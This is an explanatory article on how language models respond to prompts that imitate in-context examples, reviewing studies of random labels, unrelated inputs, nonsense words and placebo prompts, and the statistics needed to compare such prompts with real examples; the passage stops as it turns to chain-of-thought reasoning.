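# Irrelevant prompts that imitate in-context examples, and what they show about how language models use examples

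## In-context examples and the prompts that imitate them

In-context learning is the improvement a language model shows on a task when its prompt contains a few solved cases of that task, called in-context examples or demonstrations. For example, a model will often label a film review as positive or negative more accurately when the prompt includes three labelled reviews before it. An imitation prompt looks like these examples but leaves out some or all of their information. Since 2021, several groups have found that such prompts can bring much of the same improvement, even when the labels are wrong, the subject is different or the words mean nothing.

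### How a prompt sets a task

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it on a large body of text to assign a probability to each token that could come next. A user supplies text, called a prompt, and the model continues it one token at a time. The training objective doesn't explicitly include learning from examples in a prompt, which is why a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab treats this ability, called in-context learning, as a puzzle.

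The term became common through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested the model, which has 175 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the task in words and contains no examples; a one-shot prompt adds one example; a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the model's input, typically 10 to 100. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The three runs used the same weights and differed only in the text before the question.

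Many of the experiments on imitation prompts use classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers C. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write the usual procedure as follows. Given k examples, each an input x with its label y, and a new input x, the prediction is the label y in C with the highest value of

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

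Without examples, this becomes P(y | x). The scorer compares only the permitted labels, so the model gets credit on a positive input whenever it ranks "positive" above "negative", even if it gave some other word a higher probability than both. The zero-shot prompt here is the bare input, whereas Brown and colleagues also included a description of the task. Leaving out the description makes the task harder, so any added text has more room to help.

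The word "learning" is contentious. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it literally, describing models as learning to solve new problems from demonstrations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) instead describes a form of pattern completion. Brown and colleagues left the question open, explaining in a footnote that their terms do not settle whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, points to that footnote and adds that practitioners often use the term only where a model appears to be learning something new. Brown and colleagues' neutral sense is more useful here because the experiments bear on whether models learn new tasks or recognise familiar patterns.

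Solved examples are only one way that earlier text can change a later answer. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) also count instructions, explanations and role descriptions. For instance, describing a masterful French translator in the prompt can improve the translation that follows. An experimenter who replaces an instruction with an unrelated sentence is therefore testing something close to in-context learning, even without examples.

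### The four parts of an example

Here is a short film-review prompt with three examples and a question. The correct continuation is "positive".

```
The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. -> negative
A warm, funny film with a superb cast. -> positive
I checked my watch after ten minutes. -> negative
The final scene alone is worth the ticket. ->
```

Min and colleagues distinguish four things that such examples supply:

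- the distribution of the input text, meaning the kind of writing the inputs come from (short, informal remarks about films);
- the label space, meaning the set of permitted answers ("positive" and "negative");
- the input-label mapping, meaning the rule that connects each input to its correct answer (praise goes with "positive", complaint with "negative");
- the format, by which they mean chiefly the pairing of an input with a label (here, one pair to a line with an arrow between).

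Each part is evidence about what the task is, as the Stanford AI Lab post points out, and the parts overlap. Anyone who sees "positive" and "negative" after lines about films will guess that the task is sentiment without checking whether any label is right. The label words therefore hint at the mapping, but an experimenter can remove that hint without changing the mapping by using meaningless labels. One sample prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) pairs sentences about food with "foo" and phrases of praise with "bar", and the correct answer for a new sentence about a steak is "foo". The task can then be inferred only from how the examples pair inputs with labels.

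### The same prompt, rewritten

The mildest rewriting replaces each label with one drawn by coin toss from the same two words.

```
The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. -> positive
A warm, funny film with a superb cast. -> positive
I checked my watch after ten minutes. -> negative
The final scene alone is worth the ticket. ->
```

Choosing each label by coin toss leaves the reviews, the permitted answers and the layout unchanged. The mapping from reviews to labels is no longer reliable, but some of it remains, because a coin toss between two labels is right half the time, and here it was right twice out of three. Reversing every label would instead leave a consistent rule, the opposite of the true one. Giving every example the same label would remove one of the two permitted answers from the prompt. This happens by chance in a quarter of three-example prompts labelled by coin toss, but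 only about once in 33,000 prompts with sixteen examples, the default number in the experiments by Min and colleagues.

Next, keep the random labels and take the inputs from somewhere else.

```
The harbour office opens at nine on weekdays. -> positive
Copper melts at 1,085 degrees Celsius. -> negative
The committee will publish its minutes in June. -> positive
The final scene alone is worth the ticket. ->
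```

This type of prompt keeps the label space and the layout but removes the film-review text. It also removes the mapping between inputs and labels, since neither label is correct for the melting point of copper. Min and colleagues built such prompts by sampling sentences from an outside collection of news text. Restaurant reviews with correct labels would also be inputs from another domain, but they would be a much less demanding test because they preserve the mapping.

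A third rewriting uses correct examples of a different task.

```
Kenya -> Nairobi
Peru -> Lima
Norway -> Oslo
The final scene alone is worth the ticket. ->
```

The prompt still pairs inputs with answers, and its examples consistently map countries to capitals. It contains none of the film-review text, its label space or its mapping. In one respect this prompt is worse than one with less information, because it is good evidence for the wrong task, and a model that continued the pattern faithfully would name a city.

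Irrelevant examples also vary in how far their task is from the question. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked language models, mainly GPT-3.5, to write their own examples, with several degrees of irrelevance, before solving a problem. For a counting problem in base seven, the example meant to be "not applicable" was the equation 2x + 5 = 10, which is irrelevant only by a strict standard. A random mathematics problem was about marbles in a bag, and a biology problem asked how photosynthesis works. A random problem of another type asked how to bake chocolate chip cookies, which is irrelevant by almost any standard. Qin and colleagues also measured how close in meaning the examples were to the questions, using cosine similarity, which is higher for more similar texts. Over two sets of mathematics problems, the average was 0.48 for relevant examples, 0.24 for "not applicable"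 ones, 0.25 for random mathematics and 0.09 for biology.

Random words in the same layout go further.

```
lantern of seven quickly -> marble
under brisk a folded -> canoe
tin whether green slope -> marble
The final scene alone is worth the ticket. ->
```

Only the layout is left, along with the hint that answers are single words from a small set. Some studies make only part of this change. Min and colleagues kept real inputs and replaced only the labels with random English words such as "wave". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario*, used strings of random tokens with no labels. In one variant they drew the tokens only from the task's own training sentences, so the unreadable result still preserves something of the input text.

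Nonsense words can still follow a rule. Another sample prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* consists entirely of invented words, in groups of three. Groups whose words end in "-om" go with the label "quil", and groups whose words end in "-ak" go with "zorp", a rule that a reader can work out in seconds. Unlike the random words in the prompt about lanterns and canoes, these invented words contain a complete mapping, though both prompts look like gibberish at a glance.

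The last rewriting has no examples at all, only an unrelated instruction.

```
Water the ferns twice a week and keep them out of the sun.
The final scene alone is worth the ticket. ->
```

None of the four parts remains, and the model receives only some fluent English beyond the zero-shot prompt. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested such sentences, including a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock. They treated these separately from misleading instructions, which name a definite but wrong task, such as deciding whether a passage is sports news.

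### Why one result does not stand in for another

All of these prompts could be called "irrelevant", but a model's accuracy on one kind is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, especially when the prompts differ in their labels. Min and colleagues found that random labels reduced accuracy only slightly. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that giving every example the same label brought accuracy down to 12% or less in models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Varied nonsense labels also did serious damage, with the models placing between 42% and 67% of their probability on the nonsense words from the prompt. The paper proposes that a model retrieves its answer from the set of labels in the examples. If so, random labels do little harm largely because the right answer is still in that set, and findings about incorrect labels don't apply to prompts where the right label is missing. These results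 may not hold for much larger models.

Changing the inputs in the examples also has uneven effects. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 examples from SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. Accuracy fell only mildly when they replaced the reviews with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east. It fell much further in some models when they reversed each review's sentiment, usually through a negation, and corrected the label to match, so that every example was still correct. With all 32 examples edited this way, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%, although the largest recent models barely changed.

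In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, every example and the question came with an instruction that named the task as sentiment analysis and listed the two permitted answers. Their prompts with neutral facts therefore still gave the model the task and the label space. The same facts might do considerably worse in a prompt without that instruction, like the one about harbour offices and copper above.

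### Frozen models and fine-tuned models

In all the prompts so far, the model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, and the prompt can affect the answer only as text to continue. In fine-tuning, a developer runs the model on training examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The developer can also attach a prompt to every training example, and some of the best-known results on meaningless prompts come from models that researchers fine-tuned with prompts attached.

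Zhang and colleagues found that demonstrations made of random tokens helped a model find names of people, places and organisations in text. The model was BERT, a small language model from before GPT-3, which they trained on about five examples of each type of name. On one test set, its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 28.71 without demonstrations, 46.25 with real ones and 41.33 with random tokens. But the same demonstration accompanied the input in training and in testing, which Zhang and colleagues describe as crucial to the method, so the weights could adapt to that particular string. The baseline of 28.71 also came from a trained model, so it is not a zero-shot score. The experiment shows that random tokens can make fine-tuning on scarce data more effective, but it doesn't show whether a frozen model would benefit from them.

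Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned most of their models on between 4 and 256 labelled examples, and placed the instruction or the unrelated sentence inside each one. The exception in the few-shot tests was GPT-3, which stayed frozen and received about 16 examples in its prompt. Because both setups included correct labelled examples throughout, the finding that an irrelevant sentence worked about as well as a proper instruction shows what the instruction adds to examples. We can infer little from it about the fern prompt, which has no examples.

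Some models fall between the two procedures. MetaICL, one of the models that Min and colleagues tested, is a version of GPT-2 that its developers trained further on many tasks laid out as in-context examples. Its weights did not change during the tests, but its earlier training had taught it to use prompts with this layout. A strong response to layout alone is therefore less surprising in MetaICL than in a model trained only to predict ordinary text.

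### Two questions to keep apart

An imitation that scores as well as real examples has reproduced their benefit only if those examples improved on the zero-shot score. The useful measure is therefore the recovered gain, the share of that improvement that the imitation also delivers. Qiu and colleagues also tested logical reasoning with eight correct examples, which raised Llama-3.1-8B from 57.3% to 72.9% on problems of medium difficulty, a gain of 15.6 points for an imitation to recover. On the hard problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.3% with no examples and 71.5% with them, so there was no gain to recover. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found the same pattern for worked reasoning examples in strong models, where zero-shot prompts did as well or better in most settings and the examples mainly set the format of the output.

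A high recovered gain could mean that the model ignores what the examples contain, or that it could already judge film reviews and needed the prompt only to identify the task. In either case, the model would be accurate with random labels on a familiar task, so that result cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A prompt like the one with "quil" and "zorp" can, because ordinary text gives a model no reason to connect "-om" with "quil", so it would have to use the examples to answer correctly and consistently.

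## When an imitation counts as matching real examples

Suppose that a model answers 60% of questions correctly with no examples, 80% with real examples and 78% with an imitation prompt. The real examples add 20 points and the imitation adds 18, so the imitation recovers 90% of the gain. In general:

recovered gain = (imitation score − zero-shot score) ÷ (real-example score − zero-shot score)

If the model had scored 77% with no examples, the same imitation would have recovered only a third of the gain.

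A recovered gain near 100% is not enough to show that an imitation matches real examples. The test may have too few questions to reveal a difference. Both prompts may also help for reasons that have little to do with the examples' content, such as leading the model to put correct answers in a form the scorer accepts.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If an experimenter gives each prompt 200 questions, with none in common, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 78% is

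√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the real examples lead by 2 points, plus or minus 8. The data fit anything from a 10-point lead for the real examples to a 6-point lead for the imitation. Even if the 20-point gain were exact, the recovered gain could be anywhere from 50% to 130%. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so cutting it to plus or minus 2 points takes 16 times as many, or about 3,200 for each prompt.

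With 200 questions, a significance test would find no significant difference between the two prompts, because the interval includes zero. This doesn't show that they are equivalent, since a small enough test will fail to detect a difference between almost any two prompts. To show equivalence, the experimenter has to decide in advance how large a difference would still be unimportant, and then find that the whole interval lies within that margin. A margin of 4 points here would require the imitation to recover at least 80% of the gain. A test with 200 questions per prompt could not establish this even if the two scores were identical. With 3,200, the interval would run from 0 to 4 points and barely fit within the margin.

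Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, apply the same caution to comparisons between models. When the interval for the gap between two models includes zero, they name no winner, which they note is not evidence of a tie. The caution also applies to the benefit of real examples. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics. Eight examples raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score from 0.845 to 0.897, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). They estimate that reliably detecting a gain of this size would take at least 700 articles.

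Experimenters can measure the difference more precisely, without adding questions, by testing both prompts on the same questions and comparing the results one by one. Suppose that, out of 200 shared questions, the model gets 10 right only with the real examples and 6 right only with the imitation. The difference is still 2 points, but the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 4, because the other 184 questions have the same result under both prompts and add no noise. Pairing helps less when the model makes different mistakes under the two prompts. If the counts were 35 and 31, about what we would expect from two unrelated sets of answers, the interval would be back to plus or minus 8.

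### When real examples add little

The recovered gain is unstable when real examples barely improve on zero-shot. Suppose real examples raise a score from 60% to 61% and an imitation raises it to 62%, for a recovered gain of 200%. In a test of 200 questions, each question is worth half a point. If the real examples led to two fewer correct answers, the formula would divide by zero, and with three fewer it would give −400%.

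Li and Ni studied a similar weakness in a standard correction for noisy measurements, which divides a correlation by an estimate of how reliable the measurements are. They applied it to two scores of how hard training images are for a model to learn. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below -1, which is impossible. They also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the correction's expected squared error is infinite even when the reliability estimate comes from separate training runs. They propose applying the correction only when the reliability is significantly above zero. The proof doesn't cover recovered gain, but it seems sensible to follow a similar rule and calculate recovered gain only where real examples clearly beat zero-shot, and otherwise to report just the three scores.

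One common reason for a small gain from examples is that the model already does nearly as well as the test allows (a ceiling). On the news articles, Gemini Flash Lite had an F1 score of 0.886 with no examples and between 0.896 and 0.922 with one to eight. Almost any harmless text would produce a score close to these, so we would learn very little from an imitation that did the same.

Real examples can also lower a score, sometimes only because of their layout. Li and Ni tested this on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. In one layout, they wrote two solved examples inline, in the same message as the question. In the other, they presented the same examples as earlier turns of a chat, with the user asking each question and the assistant answering it. The table gives average accuracy over four wordings of the instructions.

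| Model | No examples | Two examples inline | Same examples as chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 67% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 54% | 73% |
| Falcon3-3B | 86% | 88% | 88% |

The inline examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 21 points on average, and by more than 50 with one of the four wordings. The same examples did not lower it when they were presented as chat turns. Badly phrased answers can't explain the drop, because the scorer took whichever option letter the model gave the highest probability. The experiment covers only four small models and one pair of examples, but it shows that layout alone can determine whether examples produce any gain to recover.

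The formula could also mislead if an experimenter used only the inline layout. An imitation that lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 88% to 78% would have a "recovered gain" of 48%, although the imitation and the real examples both made the model worse. Both also need the same layout, because an imitation in chat turns would have an unfair advantage over real examples written inline.

### Gains that come from the form of the answer

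A model capable of finding the right answer can still lose credit for how it responds. On the news task, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 0.525 with no examples and 0.865 with one. A single example can illustrate only one of the four topics, so it probably helped mainly by showing the model what an answer should look like. If so, a meaningless article followed by a topic label might have helped about as much. But format may not explain all of these results, since the score fell to 0.553 with eight examples.

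An early attempt to measure this effect came from Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*. They tested four models of the time, including versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on nine classification tasks with five correct examples per prompt. They first separated out two kinds of invalid answer. Some were outside the label space, such as "neutral" when the only options were "positive" and "negative". Others meant one of the permitted labels but used a wording that the scorer didn't recognise, such as "none-entailment" for "non-entailment". All remaining answers were valid, whether right or wrong. They then compared the answers to each question with and without examples, and split the gain into three parts:

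- **label space**: correct answers gained when a response moved from outside the label space to a valid label, minus correct answers lost by the opposite move;
- **format**: the same calculation for responses with an unrecognised wording;
- **discrimination**: valid answers that changed from wrong to right, minus valid answers that changed from right to wrong.

Each part is then divided by the number of questions. For example, suppose that adding examples turns 30 invalid answers out of 200 into correct ones, fixes 12 valid but wrong answers, and makes 10 correct answers wrong. The total gain is 16 percentage points, of which 15 come from label space and format and 1 from discrimination. An imitation that only corrected the 30 invalid answers would recover 94% of the gain without making the model better at telling classes apart.

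Long and colleagues found that label space and format accounted for much of the gain from examples, and that both contributed positively for every model and task. Discrimination was negative for at least one model on every dataset, because the examples made about as many valid answers wrong as they corrected. An instruction listing the permitted labels worked about as well as examples in every model except Llama 2, and adding examples to that instruction helped little. When the researchers replaced every label in the examples with a wrong one, discrimination fell sharply, but the examples still turned about as many invalid answers into valid ones as before.

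Long and colleagues suggest this may explain why wrong labels hurt performance so little in the experiments by Min and colleagues. It can't be the whole explanation, because the scorer in those experiments compared only the permitted labels, so every answer was valid from the start. More recent models may also give fewer invalid answers for examples to correct. In the tests by Dwivedi and Soni, every answer from Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini was readable, with or without examples.

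The scoring method can also distort the results. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared rigid scoring methods with a second language model that judged whether each answer was correct. They gave Gemma-2 the same questions from ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, in 12 prompt templates. When they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule-based scorer could already recognise equivalent expressions, and the two methods gave similar results.

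Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format, not the examples, but the same kind of scoring error could easily make an imitation appear to match real examples. If a scorer rejects many correct zero-shot answers, any text that gets the model to answer in the expected form will raise the score a lot, whether or not the examples are real. Scoring by probabilities doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, since the rigid method in the Gemma-2 comparison used probabilities.

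Scoring errors may also grow with the number of examples. Dwivedi and Soni report that Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score with five examples rose from 0.256 to 0.785 after they replaced the program that extracted labels from its answers. With no examples, the same change raised the score only from 0.796 to 0.907. The apparent harm from adding examples therefore shrank from 0.540 to 0.122. The exact figures are doubtful, however, because the paper's explanation doesn't match its code. According to the paper, the original program missed the label in a sample answer, but that program looks for a label anywhere in the answer and should have found it.

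### Searches and averages

A researcher who tries many imitations and reports the best one is likely to overestimate its accuracy. Suppose 20 imitations all have a true accuracy of 78%, and the researcher tests each on a different set of 200 questions. By luck alone, the best of them will score about 83% on average, which beats real examples with a true accuracy of 80%. To make the comparison fair, the researcher needs to put as much effort into choosing the real examples, then test both winners on new questions. *Spurious Prompts* (2026), for instance, compares the irrelevant prompts from its search with prompts from PromptWizard, an automatic prompt optimiser.

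Averages can hide effects that go in opposite directions. On ARC-Easy, Li and Ni found that Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B with no examples and 16.6 points ahead with two inline examples. Its average lead of 6.4 points describes neither setting well. Across four benchmarks, 16 of 270 model pairs switched order between the two settings, and averaging the settings produced a single winner for 15 of them. Averaging recovered gain across tasks has the same problem. An imitation that recovers 160% of the gain on one task and 20% on another averages 90%, even though it doesn't match real examples on either task.

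Equal scores on a single task can also hide different behaviour. If two prompts each lead to 156 correct answers out of 200, there could be as many as 88 questions that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of answers from all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template, although average accuracy was stable. Experimenters therefore need to compare individual answers, not just scores, to find out whether an imitation has the same effect as real examples.

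### Placebo prompts

Real examples make a prompt longer, and extra length could affect a model whatever the text contains. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) reports that length had little effect on models that answer questions about images. Misleading paragraphs lowered accuracy substantially, but neutral paragraphs of the same length left it close to 100%. Because the models started at 100%, the test could detect harm from added length but not benefit.

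Length seems to have mattered more in *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a study of how well AI agents persuade one another. In some versions, the researchers replaced the persuading agent's reasoning with padding or a repeated conclusion of exactly the same length. They attribute a substantial part of the apparent benefit of reasoning to length and repetition. Content still mattered, because substituting another agent's reasoning on the same question made the message much less persuasive. Because the results are mixed, including a control prompt of the same length is safer than assuming that length has no effect.

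This kind of control keeps the form of the prompt but removes the content that is supposed to help, and some researchers call it a placebo. In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) used placebos with a 125-million-parameter model they had trained only on French. When they placed pairs of French and English words before English test questions, scores on three tasks appeared to rise by 5 to 9 points. Part of the rise came from a change in the answer format, because only the prompts with vocabulary used French answer words. They then kept the French answer format in every prompt and compared three kinds of word pair.

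| Task | No vocabulary | Relevant pairs | Unrelated pairs | English words paired with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| MNLI (whether one text follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another) | 32.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.0% |

On average, relevant vocabulary added 2.33 points and unrelated vocabulary added 2.60, so the unrelated vocabulary recovered just over 110% of the gain. English words paired with themselves, which contain no translation, added 1.60. The gain from relevant vocabulary is therefore not evidence that the translations helped.

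This is weak evidence about in-context examples in general. Word pairs aren't solved examples of any of the three tasks, and the model could barely do the tasks. Answering "yes" to every BoolQ question would score about 62%, and guessing among the three MNLI labels about 33%. Wasserman and Beauchemin found that retraining the model on the same text in a different order changed its score on a related test by 4.9 points, more than any of the average gains from vocabulary. They designed these checks after seeing the earlier results. They recommend testing any added text against unrelated text of the same length.

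*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether small code-writing models can use information about the errors in a failed program. İşcan preregistered the placebos and the criteria for success, meaning he set them before the main test. The main test used 40 difficult programming tasks, with four attempts per task for each type of prompt. A task counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the public tests.

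One prompt contained real information about the errors. The first placebo kept the task and layout but replaced that information with irrelevant text. The second gave plausible error information from a different task. İşcan would attribute a gain to the prompt's content only if the system solved at least five more tasks with the real prompt than with either placebo, and at least three more than a baseline version that did not update as it went along.

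An early version of the first placebo omitted the programming task along with the error information, so almost any prompt that stated the task would have outperformed it, whether or not the error information was useful. İşcan noticed the mistake in a pilot and restored the task.

In the main test, the model solved 10 of the 40 tasks with real error information in the prompt and 12 with the first placebo, so the real content failed to meet the criteria. İşcan also tried putting the information into the model's weights by training small add-on modules, called adapters, on 1,964 examples. The model solved 8 tasks with the adapter trained on real errors, the same number as without an adapter, and 10 with an adapter trained on the same errors shuffled so that they no longer matched their tasks. The recovered gain can't be calculated for the adapters, because the real errors brought no gain and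 the formula would divide by zero.

İşcan says that the study did not test for equivalence. With 40 tasks, the interval around the difference between 10 and 12 would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points if the two sets of results were independent. Pairing could narrow it, but a modest benefit from real error information would still be easy to miss, and the criterion of five extra tasks required a lead of 12.5 points. The prompts also had the same number of attempts but not exactly the same length. The results don't support the claim that the error information helped these small models, but it could still have a smaller effect or help a more capable model.

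## Examples from the right task with wrong labels, inputs or reasoning

Much of the interest in imitation prompts goes back to a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, who corrupted one part of the examples at a time and measured the effect on the score. The study is best known for their finding that random labels barely lower the score. The models they tested are now several generations old, but other researchers have since used the same approach on worked reasoning, computer programs and the actions of AI agents.

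### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to GPT-3. They scored each model in two ways, so the paper counts 12 models. Of their 26 datasets, 16 were classification tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. The other ten were multiple-choice tasks, where the options change with each question. They repeated most tests with five different samples of 16 examples. Because of limited resources, they ran GPT-3 and a 13-billion-parameter model on only six datasets.

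In nearly every model, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered the score by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL, which its developers had trained further on in-context examples, lost less than one point.

The researchers then made every label wrong in nine of the datasets and tested two models. MetaICL kept 92% of the gain from examples in classification and 100% in multiple choice, and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice. In classification, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points but still did significantly better than with no examples. When a task has only two labels, making every label wrong reverses the rule, so a model that followed the examples would score far below chance. Neither model did, although some larger models follow reversed labels more readily.

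Some of the losses were small because examples with correct labels had helped little or not at all. Under one of the two scoring methods, three of the models were no better than guessing on many classification datasets, even with correct labels. Under the other method, the 13-billion-parameter model did significantly better with no examples than with correctly labeled ones. Min and colleagues point out both problems and give these results less weight. They also found datasets that didn't fit the average. For example, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on sentences from financial news.

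The number of examples made little difference to the main result. With 4 to 16 examples, random labels usually lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points, but the loss was 4.4 points in classification with only four examples. Scores also rose little after the first eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random, whereas a model in ordinary training usually improves quickly as it gets more labelled data. Min and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples is enough to convey the kind of text, the permitted answers and the layout, and that more examples would mainly help a model that was learning the input-label mapping.

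### Two ways to score an answer

The scoring procedure described earlier, which picks the label with the highest probability after the question, is the direct method. The channel method reverses the order of inputs and labels, and picks the label that makes the input most probable:

P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y)

A channel version of the film-review prompt looks like this.

```
negative -> The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.
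positive -> A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
negative -> I checked my watch after ten minutes.
positive -> The final scene alone is worth the ticket.
```

The scorer calculates the probability the model assigns to the last review after the label "positive", then does the same with "negative". It predicts the label that gives the review the higher probability. By Bayes' theorem, this is a reasonable way to compare the labels as long as they have equal prior probability.

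Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random English words. Models using the direct method, which have to predict a label, lost 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the correct set. Models using the channel method, which have to predict a review instead, lost at most 2 points and sometimes improved, probably because they gained little from seeing the permitted labels when they never had to produce one.

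Replacing the inputs with unrelated news sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method. In multiple choice, directly scored GPT-J did significantly worse with these prompts than with no examples. The exception was directly scored MetaICL, probably because of its extra training. With only random news sentences and random labels, it kept 95% of the gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice.

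Pairing inputs with labels also mattered. Listing only inputs or only labels worked about as badly as giving no examples, or worse. But channel models kept 75% to 87% of the gain when each input was paired with a random English word. Even a prompt with correct inputs could fail if it looked unusual. Repeating the test question 16 times, each time with a random label, gave significantly worse results than most other kinds of example.

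The correctness of the labels had little effect on the average score, but the kind of text and the set of labels, which are also part of an example's content, often had a large one. The finding about random labels therefore doesn't show that content is unimportant. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the rule that connects inputs to labels, but that they did learn if it also includes adapting to the kind of text and the permitted answers. In a reply to reviewers, they added that random labels were very unlikely to work on tasks whose rule had hardly appeared in the model's training.

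### Where correct labels matter

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) argued that the averages hid large differences between tasks. They used the direct method on 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and measured accuracy, where Min and colleagues had used an F1 score. They varied the percentage of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the results. On average, accuracy fell by as much as 0.309 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, or about 31 points between all correct and all wrong. On individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

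They also calculated the share of the gain lost with random labels, which is one minus the recovered gain. The table shows some of their accuracy scores, with the recovered gain added where accuracy was clearly higher with correct examples than with none.

| Task | Model | No examples | All labels wrong | Random labels | Correct labels | Gain recovered by random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
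| Film reviews (SST-2) | GPT-NeoX | 74.5% | 70.7% | 84.9% | 88.3% | 76% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | GPT-J | 75.5% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 90.3% | −148% |
| Types of question (TREC) | GPT-NeoX | 21.2% | 34.8% | 42.6% | 67.4% | 46% |
| Financial news | GPT-NeoX | 21.9% | 25.0% | 33.6% | 80.2% | 20% |
| Medical question pairs | GPT-NeoX | 49.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | – |
| Hate speech | GPT-NeoX | 89.5% | 13.2% | 71.3% | 85.0% | – |

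On film reviews, examples with random labels gave GPT-NeoX most of the benefit of correctly labeled ones, but left GPT-J far worse off than with no examples. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on which examples the prompt includes. Over five samples, GPT-NeoX's score with random labels had a standard deviation of 11 points. Even so, differences this large make it hard to defend a general claim that correct labels are unimportant.

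Averaging across tasks can make correct labels look less important than they are. Yoo and colleagues found that labels tended to have little effect on tasks where the models struggled even with correct examples, so including many such tasks lowers the average effect. In the medical questions task, for example, GPT-NeoX had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, and it scored close to chance under every condition.

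On the hate-speech dataset, wrong labels caused a large drop, but correct examples didn't improve on zero-shot either. The zero-shot accuracy and F1 score are what a model would get by always giving the most common label. When the researchers shuffled the correct labels among the examples, which breaks the mapping but keeps each label as common as before, accuracy was again 89.5%. Much of the harm from the wrong labels therefore probably came from making the rare label look common. Yoo and colleagues tested for this by balancing the labels in the examples for datasets with very unequal label frequencies. The average slope there was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so label frequency does not explain the whole effect.

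Accuracy depended less on correct labels when the setup used the channel method, a more detailed task description, or a correction for the model's existing preference for certain labels. It depended more on correct labels when the prompt contained more examples. These differences in setup may explain much of the disagreement between the two groups, since Min and colleagues used the channel method for many of their classification results.

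In another test, Yoo and colleagues replaced each class's label word with a letter, number or random word, and used the same replacement for that class throughout the prompt. Models did better with these prompts than with prompts that assigned ordinary label words at random, so they must have used some information from the way the examples paired inputs with labels.

### Invalid reasoning

In chain-of-thought prompting, each example includes the reasoning steps between the question and the answer, and the model writes out its own steps before answering a new question. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the steps in the examples have to make sense.

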